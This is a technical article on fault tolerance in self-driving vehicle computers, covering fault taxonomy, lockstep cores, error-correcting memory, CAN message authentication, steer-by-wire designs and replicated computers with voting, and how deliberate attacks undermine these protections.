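# Fault Tolerance in Intelligent Vehicle Computers: Hardware Faults and Deliberate Attacks

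## Faults, attacks and what a self-driving vehicle's computers must survive

Fault tolerance is the ability of a computer system to keep delivering correct service when something in it goes wrong. Engineers developed the main techniques (detecting errors, replicating computers, containing faults and recovering from them) for machines such as aircraft and spacecraft, which cannot stop for repairs during flight. Cars long needed little of this because a driver could take over from a failed computer, but a self-driving vehicle has no driver to do so. It also has radio links, software updates and diagnostic ports through which an outsider may reach its computers, so they must survive both accidental hardware faults and deliberate attacks.

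The same techniques often protect against both hardware faults and deliberate attacks. But each technique depends on an assumption about how parts fail, commonly that they fail rarely and independently, and an attacker can set out to violate that assumption. How much protection then remains varies by technique.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong steering command

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms that most of the field uses. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The definition includes "adjudged or hypothesized" because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause.

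Suppose a steering controller stores the target angle for the front wheels, 2 degrees, as a 32-bit floating-point number, and a neutron from a cosmic-ray shower hits the memory chip. As Amel Solouki, Angizi and Violante (2024) explain in *Dependability in Embedded Systems*, an energetic particle can deposit enough charge in the semiconductor to toggle the transistors that hold a stored bit. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The flip is the fault, and its effect depends on which bit flips. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes 2 degrees to about 2.0000002, a difference too small to notice. Flipping the sign bit turns the wheels 2 degrees the other way. Flipping one particular bit of the exponent changes 2 degrees to 32, which is close to full lock on an ordinary car.

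The wrong number in memory is the error, and so far nothing has happened to the car. Controllers compute a fresh angle many times a second, so the program may well overwrite the bad value before reading it, and then the error vanishes without a trace. If the program reads it first, the error spreads. The calculation turns a wrong angle into a wrong torque request, and the request leaves the controller in a message. At that moment the controller has failed. To the computer in the steering motor, the message is a fault arriving from outside; it produces an error there, the motor obeys, and the car leaves its lane. The chain therefore repeats at each level of the system:

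fault → error → failure of one component → fault for the next component → …

Other landing places give other symptoms. According to Amel Solouki and colleagues, an upset in a control register can freeze the processor, and one in the instruction cache can crash the program, execute a wrong instruction, or merely cost some time while the processor fetches the instruction again. They add that most fault-tolerance methods aim at corrupted data and leave hangs and crashes relatively unaddressed. (At one point they also list single-event upsets among "permanent" effects. The bit does stay wrong until something rewrites it, but the cell itself is undamaged, and the usual practice, theirs included elsewhere, is to count the fault as transient.)

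### Kinds of fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions: whether the fault arises in development or in use, inside or outside the system, from nature or from people, in hardware or in software, with or without malice, deliberately or not, by accident or by incompetence, and whether it is permanent or transient. These allow 256 combinations, but many make no sense (a fault caused by cosmic rays cannot be malicious, for example), and they found 31 that are likely to occur. Four of the distinctions sort some possible vehicle faults as follows.

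| Fault | Origin | Malicious? | Deliberate? | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit | natural | does not apply | does not apply | transient |
| A solder joint cracks with age | natural | does not apply | does not apply | permanent |
| A programmer mistypes a speed limit | human-made | no | no | permanent |
| A manufacturer leaves out message authentication to save cost | human-made | no | yes | permanent |
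| A supplier's employee hides a trapdoor in the code | human-made | yes | follows from the malice | permanent |
| An intruder sends forged braking messages | human-made | yes | follows from the malice | transient |

Between permanent and transient lie intermittent faults, which come, go and come back, such as crosstalk between neighbouring wires.

The fault in the fourth row is hard to describe in everyday language because the manufacturer left authentication out deliberately but without malice. Avižienis and colleagues trace most such faults in development to trade-offs over performance, convenience or money, and observe that people often recognise them as faults only after a failure. Operators commit them too, for example by breaking a procedure without realising what might happen. The vehicle literature mostly uses a coarser distinction. *Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security*,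 a white paper from IFIP Working Group 10.4, an international group of dependability researchers, contrasts "accidental and intentional faults". Here and below, "intentional" means malicious, so the manufacturer's cost-saving omission counts as accidental.

Malicious faults are either malicious logic, such as a Trojan horse planted during development or a virus that arrives later, or intrusion attempts, which can be physical. An attacker may disturb the power supply, use radiation, or, in an example from Avižienis and colleagues, heat memory chips with a hairdryer until they produce errors that let software break its security rules. An attack could therefore have caused the flipped bit in the steering controller, and examining the memory cell would not show whether it did.

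An external fault usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it do harm. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intruder who uses a software flaw to a particle that "exploits" missing shielding. Error and failure follow in the same way in both cases, but the statistics differ. Neutrons strike at random, whereas an attacker can look for a weak chip, wait until the car is in a bend and try again after a miss.

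Redundant, identical computers protect against hardware faults on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. They do not protect against a reproducible design fault, because every copy contains it, and Avižienis and colleagues conclude that the copies then need separate designs. The typical vulnerability is a design fault, such as a missing check on the length of an input, so three identical computers would all have the same vulnerability.

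### The computers on board

An automated vehicle's software usually works as a pipeline, although some developers now merge several of its stages into one neural network. Cameras, radars and often lidars (laser scanners) measure the surroundings, while satellite positioning and inertial sensors measure the vehicle's own movement. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the path into commands for steering, brakes and motor. Later stages often don't receive sensor data directly, so if perception misses a cyclist, planning can compute a path through the cyclist's position.

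The stages also differ in how quickly they must recover from an error. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, originally divided the driving task into operational functions, such as steering within the lane, with a time constant of milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane, with a time constant of seconds. The Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), replaced both definitions with wording that has no time scale, but the engineering difference remains. A half-second recovery may be tolerable in the route planner but far too slow in the steering loop.

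All this runs on electronic control units, or ECUs. A conventional car has dozens of them, and each typically does one job, such as controlling the engine, brakes, airbags or windows. They exchange messages over shared networks. The most common is the Controller Area Network (CAN), designed in the 1980s. Every unit on a CAN network receives every message, and the basic protocol has no way to verify who sent it. Newer vehicles add Ethernet for high-volume data such as camera images.

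Manufacturers are replacing many small ECUs with a few powerful central computers. Zonal controllers, one for each region of the car, connect the nearby sensors and actuators. This saves wiring and simplifies software updates, but faults can spread more easily between functions. When windows and brakes had separate ECUs, a failed window controller could do little to the brakes. In a central computer, the two functions may share a processor, memory and a power supply. Designers therefore have to restore the lost separation by dividing the computer into fault-containment units, parts that they assume will fail as a whole without damaging others.

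Sharing also lets one computer stand in for another. Heinrich, Plinke and Braasch, in *Reliability-based safeguarding of automated traffic systems*, suggest that when a control unit for a driving function fails, the vehicle could move that function to the unit that normally runs the infotainment. This is a sensible way to handle a burnt-out chip without a dedicated spare. It is a more doubtful defence against an intruder, because infotainment units tend to carry some of the car's radio links and are among the likelier places for a break-in.

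### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state that harms nobody, usually by switching off. A fail-operational system keeps delivering its essential service after a fault, for at least a specified time. A car needs one or the other depending on what the human in it is doing.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 1 the system steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both, but at both levels the driver must keep watching the road. At level 3 the system drives and the driver may attend to other things, but must take over on request. At level 4 no human needs to be ready to take over. Level 3 and 4 systems drive only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions (roads, weather, time of day, area) for which the manufacturer designed them, whereas level 5 systems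 have no such limit.

For most of the history of car electronics, a computer could safely shut down because the driver could still control the car. If a power-steering computer detects an error in itself, it can switch off, and the driver goes on steering with a heavier wheel. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and the driver made the loss of a computer minor. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, also takes the driver into account. It assigns each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, according to how severe the possible harm is, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver or others involved could control it. With nobody at the wheel, the last factor does little to lower the required level.

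Heinrich and colleagues, who work for a reliability consultancy, set the requirements by SAE level. Up to level 2, the driver monitors the car and the design needs no fallback mode. At level 3, the system must be temporarily fail-operational, able to keep manoeuvring until the driver has taken over. At levels 4 and 5, nobody will take over, and they regard fail-operational design as unavoidable. Their employer may benefit commercially from this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports it. If a level 3 driver needs ten seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car moving at 130 km/h travels about 360 metres in that time.

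A self-driving vehicle that develops a serious fault must still be able to control itself until it has stopped. EU rules require a vehicle that can no longer drive itself to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. This ends in a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The European Commission asks that the manoeuvre aim at a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², with harder braking allowed after a severe failure. From a speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a*, the stop takes *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/2*a* metres. At 130 km/h (36 m/s) and 4 m/s², that is nine seconds and about 160 metres, during which the car still has to sense its surroundings, steer and brake. The vehicle must also stop in the safest possible place, and if that is a lay-by two kilometres on, some on-board system must keep driving for a minute or more after the fault.

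The same rules require the driving system to diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a failure has weakened the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for the remaining performance, and the vehicle may move off again only after self-checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause is gone. These duties apply to "malfunctioning behaviour", which the European Commission defines as a failure or unintended behaviour of a component with respect to its design intent. The definition does not mention the cause, so it covers a steering controller that sends an altered value of 32 degrees, whether a neutron or an intruder changed the number. The text otherwise addresses attacks in a short, separate point, which requires protection from unauthorised access under UN Regulation No 155 but does not specify what the vehicle should do once an intruder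 has gained access.

### Numerical targets

IFIP Working Group 10.4 thought that self-driving vehicles probably need the kind of specifications that engineers have applied to aircraft and spacecraft computers. It proposed that, if failure means a fatal crash, the allowable rate should be no greater than "a very small number such as" 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one fatal crash in a hundred million hours. The group offered the figure as an illustration and did not derive it.

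In a footnote to the 2022 rules, the European Commission also gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, based on current EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport. The March 2026 amendment did not change the footnote, although the Commission now considers it appropriate to start lifting the cap of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, beginning with automated valet parking. For a fleet of 100,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day, a rate of 10⁻⁷ would mean one death every ten days, and 10⁻⁸ would mean one fatal crash every hundred days.

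One figure counts crashes and the other counts deaths, and a single crash can kill several people. Even after a correction for that, the working group's figure is several times stricter. Neither is a computer failure rate, because most computer failures kill nobody if the vehicle then stops safely, and a car can kill someone while all its computers work as designed. A simulation by Heinrich and colleagues of two control units, each running two software units, illustrates the gap between failure rates and death rates. The system was available 99.8 per cent of the time over twelve months, but had only about an 86 per cent chance of getting through the year without a system failure. If the twelve months are counted as continuous operation, that is roughly 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ system failures per hour, about 170 times the EU's indicative figure for deaths. The example demonstrates a method of calculation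 and does not describe a real car. A design with those numbers would meet the EU figure only if fewer than one such failure in 170 caused a death and there were no deaths from other causes.

Deaths are also so rare that measuring safety by them takes a long time. In its comments on the draft rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the Commission to count serious injuries as well and to tighten the standard over time, but the footnote still refers only to fatalities.

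These figures are poorly suited to attacks. A rate per hour makes sense for neutrons and worn solder joints, because the past frequency of such faults helps predict their future frequency. Accident statistics provide little information about cyberattacks, and an attack that works on one car may work on the same day on every car with the same software, so its expected harm does not grow smoothly with hours driven. IFIP Working Group 10.4 listed as an open question whether anyone can measure the security of an intelligent vehicle quantitatively.

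### Origin of the joint treatment

The practice of treating accidents and attacks together predates the self-driving car. It comes from research on dependable computing, largely by Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP). In 1980, the year the group was formed, it began working with a committee of the IEEE Computer Society on common terms. Their 1992 book added malicious faults to the classification of faults and security to the attributes of a dependable system. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues wrote that the dependability and security communities had followed "distinct, but convergent paths". Dependability researchers had realised that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem, and security researchers that they had focused too much on secrecy and too little on integrity and availability.

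*On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, applies the vocabulary to robots. It distinguishes an operator's mistake from an intrusion, and lists replication as a remedy for both hardware faults and intrusions. For hardware faults, it gives a condition under which replication works: comparing two units detects errors if the same fault does not affect both at once. For intrusions, it adds cryptography and spreading data fragments over several machines, but gives no such condition. Since 2014, the International Workshop on Safety and Security of Intelligent Vehicles (SSIV), held at the main scientific conference on dependable computer systems, has brought together work on faults and attacks in vehicles.

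IFIP Working Group 10.4 ran its own vehicle project from 2019 to 2024. Its early proposal, *Intelligent Autonomous Systems Project*, emphasized artificial intelligence in autonomous vehicles and suggested grading failures by severity, from mere contact with an object through property damage and injury to death. The later white paper set the project's scope mainly at SAE levels 3 to 5. Project members offered manufacturers, standards bodies and regulators free advice on measures, standards, machine learning, design methods, and assurance and certification. Under design methods, the group listed the familiar techniques for tolerating accidental and intentional faults, expected that machine learning might require new ones, and asked whether a shared error or security flaw could cause gridlock or a catastrophe across many vehicles. The project ended in February 2024 with a presentation of its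 findings at the group's 85th meeting, according to IFIP Insights' *WG 10.4 Concludes Multi-Year Project on Intelligent Vehicle Dependability and Security* (2024).

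## Detecting errors in processors, memory and messages

A car's computers can restart, switch to a spare or stop the vehicle only after some mechanism has detected an error. Detection and reaction must both fit within the fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. This interval is usually on the order of milliseconds, according to *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Engineers can record when a fault occurs, but their judgment of when the hazard begins is subjective, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), which makes the interval less exact. For example, if a steering controller sends 32 degrees instead of 2, someone has to decide whether the hazard begins when the wheels start to turn or when the car crosses the lane marking.

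### Two cores in lockstep

A lockstep chip contains two identical processor cores. Both receive the same instructions and inputs, but only the first core's outputs reach the rest of the chip. A comparator checks the two cores' outputs at every clock cycle and raises an alarm at the first difference. If a neutron flips a bit in one core's copy of the steering angle, the outputs stay equal until that core uses the value, and the alarm follows within a few cycles.

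Many designs run the second core a cycle or two behind the first. The hardware delays the second core's inputs, and delays the first core's outputs by the same amount before comparing them with the second's. The offset guards against disturbances that reach both cores at once, such as a dip in the supply voltage. If both cores were at the same step of a calculation, the dip could corrupt them in the same way and produce identical wrong answers. The offset puts them at different steps, so their results will probably differ. At 200 MHz, a two-cycle offset delays the comparison by 10 nanoseconds.

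*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls dual-core lockstep the dominant mechanism for ASIL D. It also lists delayed lockstep as an open research direction, which may be true of RISC-V chips, but delayed lockstep is already common on established automotive microcontrollers. Amel Solouki and colleagues count lockstep among the few techniques that catch both silently corrupted data and hangs. Lockstep misses errors that reach both cores, such as a bug in the program or a wrong value from memory. The comparator also cannot identify which of the two cores is at fault, so the system usually resets or shuts down. Identifying the correct result requires a third computer and a majority vote.

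### Memory, watchdogs, self-tests and redundant threads

Error-correcting memory can detect and correct some errors that lockstep misses. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each of the first seven records the parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) of a different selection of bits. When the processor reads the data, the memory controller recomputes the parities. The pattern of mismatches gives the position of a single flipped bit, which the controller flips back. The eighth bit records the parity of the whole word, including the other check bits. Two flips leave this parity unchanged, so the controller can distinguish them from a single flip and reports an error it cannot correct.

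Three flipped bits in a word look like one to the controller, which may then "correct" a bit that was right. A single particle can flip several neighbouring cells. Amel Solouki and colleagues describe these multi-bit upsets as less common than single upsets but potentially more serious. Chip designers often spread the bits of each word over distant cells so that neighbouring cells belong to different words. The controller checks a word when it is read, so a flipped bit in an unread word can remain for hours until a second bit flips. Many controllers therefore read through the whole memory in the background and repair single errors. These methods don't catch a core's calculation errors, because if a core computes 32 degrees by mistake, the controller stores valid check bits for 32.

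A watchdog timer detects hangs. It counts down and resets the processor unless the program restarts the count in time. If a control loop takes 10 ms and the watchdog allows 15, a frozen processor can go undetected for up to 15 ms, which may be too long for steering. A tighter limit risks resetting a healthy program during one slow cycle. Some watchdogs also reject a restart that comes too early, which catches a program that skips part of its loop. A watchdog does not detect wrong numbers that arrive on schedule. It also needs its own clock, or a single oscillator failure will stop both it and the processor. Some chips also include a "safety island", a group of separate cores that supervises the watchdogs and controls emergency transitions.

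Self-tests check for permanent damage, as most transient errors have vanished by the time a test runs. At start-up, built-in circuits feed test patterns through the processor's logic and compare the responses with known good ones. During driving, the processor can run shorter tests between its other jobs. A part that breaks just after one test goes unnoticed until the next. This gap, which Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary lists as the diagnostic test interval, can last a whole journey if the tests run only at start-up. Self-tests are most useful for checking the other detectors. A comparator stuck at "equal" does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed during trouble-free driving, but a test can reveal the fault by feeding it two different values.

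Redundant multithreading does in software roughly what lockstep does in hardware. The program runs a calculation twice, as two threads on two cores of an ordinary multicore chip, and compares the results. The designer can choose which calculations to duplicate. This method catches transient and permanent faults in either core, but the simplest version compares results only at the end of the calculation, perhaps a millisecond after the fault. The threads also share a power supply and an operating system, so a fault in either can affect both threads. A hung thread delivers no result to compare, so a watchdog is still needed to detect hangs.

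### Diagnostic coverage and the ASIL D targets

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's dangerous failures that its detectors detect. A processor with 1,000 failures per 10⁹ hours fails about once every 114 years of continuous operation. If all these failures are dangerous, 99 per cent coverage leaves 10 undetected per 10⁹ hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

ISO 26262 uses three metrics to assess hardware. In what follows, *λ* is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, *λ*ₛ is the rate of faults that can violate a safety requirement on their own and that no mechanism stops, and *λ*ₗ is the rate of latent faults, which stay undetected and cause harm only in combination with a second fault.

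- The single-point fault metric is 1 − *λ*ₛ/*λ*. ASIL D requires at least 99 per cent.
- The latent fault metric is 1 − *λ*ₗ/(*λ* − *λ*ₛ). The ASIL D target is at least 90 per cent, as *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5* lists it.
- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures is the rate at which such failures violate the safety requirement. For ASIL D, *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* gives a target of less than one per hundred million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

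The example processor only just meets the first target. It also uses up the whole of the third, leaving no allowance for the sensors, power supply and motor driver that serve the same steering function. Its designer needs either a more reliable part or better coverage, such as 99.9 per cent, which would leave 10⁻⁹ per hour. A part with only 100 failures per 10⁹ hours and 90 per cent coverage would leave the same 10⁻⁸ per hour as the example processor, but would fail the single-point metric.

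Latent faults add little to the failure rate as long as faults are independent. If the comparator fails silently at a rate of 10 per 10⁹ hours and is never tested over a life of 10,000 driving hours, the chance that it has already failed when a core fails is, on average, 0.005 per cent. Multiplying this by the core's failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ double failures per hour, far below the target. This calculation does not hold for an attacker who disables the comparator and then corrupts the core, because the two failures are no longer independent.

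### Checking one fast processor with several slow ones

Lockstep suits small microcontroller cores, such as those in Renesas's RH850 and Arm's Cortex-R52. Wang and colleagues say it takes more than twice the area and power of a single core, which they consider prohibitive for large processors that reorder instructions to gain speed. They instead run the program on one fast core and check it on four small ones. Hardware divides the fast core's run into segments and records the register contents at both ends of each segment and every memory access in between. Each small core replays a segment from its recorded start and compares its results with the record. If every segment checks out, and each starts in the state in which the previous one ended, the whole run was correct. The small cores keep up because they work on different segments at the same time.

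Earlier designs of this kind checked application programs but not the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The kernel took only about 5 per cent of the computing time in tests by Wang and colleagues, but it contains the routines that handle memory errors and restart hung subsystems. With the kernel unchecked, nearly all programs in an embedded benchmark fell short of the 90 per cent coverage that ASIL B requires. This comparison is loose because an ASIL rating also depends on other metrics and on the development process. The new design also checks the kernel. It adds 27 per cent to the area and 29 per cent to the power of an unprotected core, and slows programs by about 2 per cent.

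For each program, Wang and colleagues injected 50,000 to 100,000 random faults into a gate-level model of the fast core. The small cores detected more than 65 per cent of them. About 30 per cent had no effect, and fewer than 2 per cent crashed the system before they were detected, though other mechanisms can detect a crash. Most detections took one or two microseconds and few took more than four, so even a one-millisecond interval would leave almost all of its length for the reaction. *MEEK* (2025), which describes the forerunner, reports that 3 microseconds sufficed for over 99.9 per cent of faults, but that test was less realistic because it injected errors into data on its way to the small cores. The newer experiment used benchmark programs, not driving software, and targeted only selected units, which make up over 80 per cent of the core's area, excluding branch predictors.

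### The same detectors under attack

If an intruder has replaced the steering program, both lockstep cores execute the same malicious instructions, so their outputs match at every cycle. Redundant threads and small checker cores also produce matching results. The memory controller computes valid check bits for the intruder's code, and the self-tests pass because the hardware is working. The watchdog doesn't trip as long as the new program keeps restarting it.

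Physical attacks resemble the faults that engineers designed these detectors to catch, so the detectors offer some protection. An attacker can disturb the supply voltage or fire an electromagnetic pulse at the chip to make it skip an instruction. Voltage-glitching equipment costs from tens of US dollars and pulse equipment from a few hundred, according to Breier and Hou (2026) in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. A comparator should detect the error if only one core skips an instruction. Yet Breier and Hou report that researchers have shown that lockstep microcontrollers certified to ASIL D are susceptible, and they conclude that functional-safety mechanisms do not provide resistance by themselves.

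Engineers calculate coverage with the single-point fault metric, which weights each fault by how likely wear or radiation is to cause it. Those likelihoods do not apply to an attacker, who can keep trying until a disturbance causes a fault in the uncovered 1 per cent. One success may be enough if it disrupts the check that new software is genuine.

Error-correcting memory has a similar weakness. Software can sometimes flip bits in one row of memory cells by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows, and an attacker who can flip three bits in one word can get past the code described above. Breier and Hou note that most demonstrations of such effects used platforms other than automotive microcontrollers. This is less reassuring for central vehicle computers, which are more like those platforms.

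Attackers can also gain access through test and service functions. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components, and seven of them involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation.

### Checksums and authentication codes

Every CAN frame carries a 15-bit checksum, which the sender computes from the rest of the frame by a fixed public rule. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the results differ. Noise that garbles a frame thoroughly has about one chance in 33,000 of leaving a matching checksum. The checksum doesn't protect against forged messages, because any CAN controller chip computes the right checksum for whatever message an attacker gives it.

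A message authentication code adds a secret key to the calculation. The receiver uses the same key to recompute the code and compares the result with the code it received. An attacker without the key can only guess the code, but could still record a genuine "steer left" message and resend it later. To prevent this, the sender also includes a freshness counter, and the receiver rejects any value that is not newer than the last one it accepted.

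Space is limited on CAN because a frame holds at most 8 bytes of data. In *Design and Analysis of Secure and Dependable Automotive CPS*, Munir and Koushanfar attach a 32-byte code to an 8-byte steering message and encrypt both. Encryption works in 16-byte blocks, so the 40 bytes become 48 and fill six frames. In *Design and Evaluation of a Reconfigurable ECU Architecture*, Poudel and Munir add an 8-byte counter and use CAN FD, a newer version of CAN with up to 64 bytes per frame. The industry standard AUTOSAR has a scheme called Secure Onboard Communication that allows shorter codes. One of its profiles sends 3 bytes of code and 1 byte of counter.

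| Protection of an 8-byte message | Bytes added to the data | Frames | Time on the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN checksum only | none (separate field) | 1 | 0.12 ms |
| 3-byte code and 1-byte counter | 4 | 2 | about 0.2 ms |
| 32-byte code, encrypted (Munir and Koushanfar) | 40 | 6 | 0.74 ms |
| 32-byte code and 8-byte counter on CAN FD (Poudel and Munir) | 40 | 1 | 0.12 ms |

A short code is feasible to guess. Three bytes have about 16.8 million possible values, so an attacker who sent guesses back to back, at 0.12 ms each, would need about half an hour on average to find a valid one. The receiver would have rejected millions of frames by then, so counting rejections should reveal the attack.

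Nilsson, Larson and Jonsson, whose scheme Munir and Koushanfar review, avoided extra frames by computing one code over four messages and sending it in pieces in the checksum fields of the next four. The receiver has to wait for all eight messages, which takes about 17 ms at the 420 steering samples per second that Munir and Koushanfar assume, with one message per sample. If the check fails, the receiver cannot tell which message was false.

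All of these schemes fail if the key leaks. Secure Onboard Communication depends on every ECU keeping its keys secret and on nobody being able to bypass its boot and update checks. Breier and Hou point out that hardware attacks target these assumptions. An intruder who controls the steering ECU's program can make it authenticate false commands. If a manufacturer puts the same key into every car of a model, an attacker can also buy a used ECU and extract the key in a laboratory, with no time limit.

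### Redundant threads and authentication in steer-by-wire

An authentication code cannot reveal errors that occur before the ECU computes it. If a flipped bit changes the steering angle before then, the receiver will accept the wrong angle as genuine. Munir and Koushanfar therefore combined authentication with redundant multithreading in a design for steer-by-wire, which replaces the steering column with computers and motors.

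The design has two ECUs at the hand wheel and two at the front axle, with three sensors and two motors at each end. One pair of ECUs turns the driver's movements into commands for the road wheels, and the other creates the resistance the driver feels at the hand wheel. Each ECU runs its critical calculations in two threads and repeats them if the results differ. If they still differ after a set number of attempts, the ECU treats the fault as permanent and uses acceptance tests to find the healthy core. An enhanced version also compares intermediate results so that it can stop a faulty run early.

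Munir and Koushanfar counted clock cycles on an Intel desktop processor, converted them to times for a 200 MHz ECU and simulated the CAN bus. Desktop cycle counts are only a rough guide to an automotive chip. In these estimates, authenticating and encrypting a message took 0.82 ms on one core, 1.11 ms with two threads and 1.15 ms with intermediate checks. When an error occurred early in decryption, the checks let the receiver detect it after 0.45 ms instead of 1.15 ms. A three-core version with voting took 1.86 ms but could correct single errors without starting again. It still took 1.86 ms with errors in four successive phases of the calculation, compared with 4.88 ms on two cores.

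Whether repeats are affordable depends on the time limit. If the sender needs *n*₁ runs of length *T*₁, the receiver *n*₂ runs of length *T*₂, and the bus *n*₃ transmissions of length *T*₃, then

*n*₁*T*₁ + *n*₂*T*₂ + *n*₃*T*₃ ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ.

With two threads and a limit of 6 ms, the sender has time for three runs (3 × 1.11 + 1.15 + 0.74 = 5.2 ms) but not a fourth, so it can tolerate two failed runs. Intermediate checks raise this to three at the sender, and to as many as six at the receiver if the errors come early. Munir and Koushanfar inserted the errors by hand at chosen points, so their figures measure how quickly the scheme reacts to errors it detects, but not its diagnostic coverage.

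The 6 ms limit is debatable. It is based on a quality score for a sudden 45-degree turn of the steering wheel at 100 km/h. The score is 11.23 with mechanical steering and falls only to 11.19 with a 6 ms delay. Poudel and Munir accept a score of 11.13, which allows a delay of 11.5 ms, and reserve 3.5 ms of that for sensors and actuators. The numbers of errors tolerated in the two studies are therefore not comparable.

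Poudel and Munir used automotive hardware, an NXP board with a 396 MHz Arm processor. The sender's work took 0.21 ms with two threads and 0.31 ms with intermediate checks. They also designed a version for a reconfigurable chip, with two copies of the encryption and authentication circuits and a spare of each. If the copies keep disagreeing, the spare repeats the calculation to identify the faulty one, then replaces it for the tens of milliseconds the chip needs to reconfigure it. In simulation, this version took 6.5 microseconds at the sender. It used less energy there than the two-thread software (6.6 against 10.6 microjoules), but slightly more at the receiver. Their figure of 4.44 ms for sending the 48 bytes over ordinary CAN looks wrong. They apparently multiplied by six a time that already covered all six frames, so CAN FD is probably about six times faster, not 37 times.

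The second study also fixed a weakness in the first. Munir and Koushanfar renew the keys each time the engine starts and claim that this prevents replay. The new keys block replayed messages from an earlier trip, but not those recorded a minute ago on the same trip. Poudel and Munir added a 64-bit counter to reject those as well.

Neither design stops an attacker who keeps the bus busy. On CAN, higher-priority messages go first. When Munir and Koushanfar added high-priority traffic to their simulation, the delay of steering commands rose by 58 per cent as the load went from 45 to 88 per cent, and rose sharply once the load passed 97 per cent. At 99 per cent, the steering could become unavailable. They were testing how much ordinary traffic the bus could carry, but an intruder can send such frames without knowing any key. A receiver can discard them only after they have taken up time on the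 bus.

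## Replicated computers, voting and shared causes of failure

A mismatch between two lockstep cores does not show which one is wrong, so a self-driving car needs at least one more replica to keep steering through a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### Duplicates, triples and spares

The lockstep principle also works with whole computers or separate programs. In duplication with comparison, two replicas do the same work, and a comparator blocks the output if their results differ. This method suits systems that have a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and switched the lights to red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two microprocessors with different programs controlled the slats and flaps, the wing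 surfaces that add lift at low speed. If their outputs differed too much for a set time, the system disconnected, and the crew could land using backup procedures.

Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third replica and a voter, which passes on the value that at least two replicas produce. If one replica computes a steering angle of 32 degrees and the other two compute 2 degrees, the voter sends 2 degrees to the steering motor and the car keeps driving without interruption.

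Another arrangement uses four computers in two self-checking pairs. The computers in each pair compare their results, and the pair stops sending at the first mismatch. The actuator then follows the other pair, which can still detect a later fault of its own and stop.

A standby spare takes over when the active computer fails. A hot spare runs continuously and can take over within milliseconds. A cold spare stays switched off, which saves power and reduces wear, but it may take seconds to start up and load the current driving state. Either kind helps only if something detects the failure. If *R* is the probability that a computer works throughout a period and *c* is the diagnostic coverage, an active computer with a hot spare fails with probability (1 − *R*)(1 − *cR*).

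The table compares these arrangements for computers that fail independently, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in an hour. It assumes perfect voters, comparators and switches.

| Arrangement | Computers | After one failure | Probability of losing the function in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single computer | 1 | stops or sends wrong commands | 10⁻⁵ |
| Duplication with comparison | 2 | stops | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
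| Hot spare, 99 per cent coverage | 2 | continues if the failure is detected | 10⁻⁷ |
| TMR | 3 | continues | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Two self-checking pairs | 4 | continues | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Duplication makes a stop twice as likely, because either computer can cause one, but a wrong command gets through only if both computers fail in the same way. With the hot spare, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 1 per cent of failures that go undetected.

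### When three replicas are worse than one

A TMR system works if all three replicas work or if exactly two do. All three work with probability *R*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), since any of the three can be the one that fails. The sum is

*R*_system = *R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³.

For *R* = 0.99 this gives 0.9997, so about 3 missions in 10,000 fail instead of 1 in 100. For *R* = 0.4 it gives 0.35, which is worse than a single computer. The difference between the triple and the single computer is

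*R*_system − *R* = *R*(1 − *R*)(2*R* − 1),

and it turns negative once *R* falls below one half. At that point each replica is more likely to have failed than not, and so is the majority.

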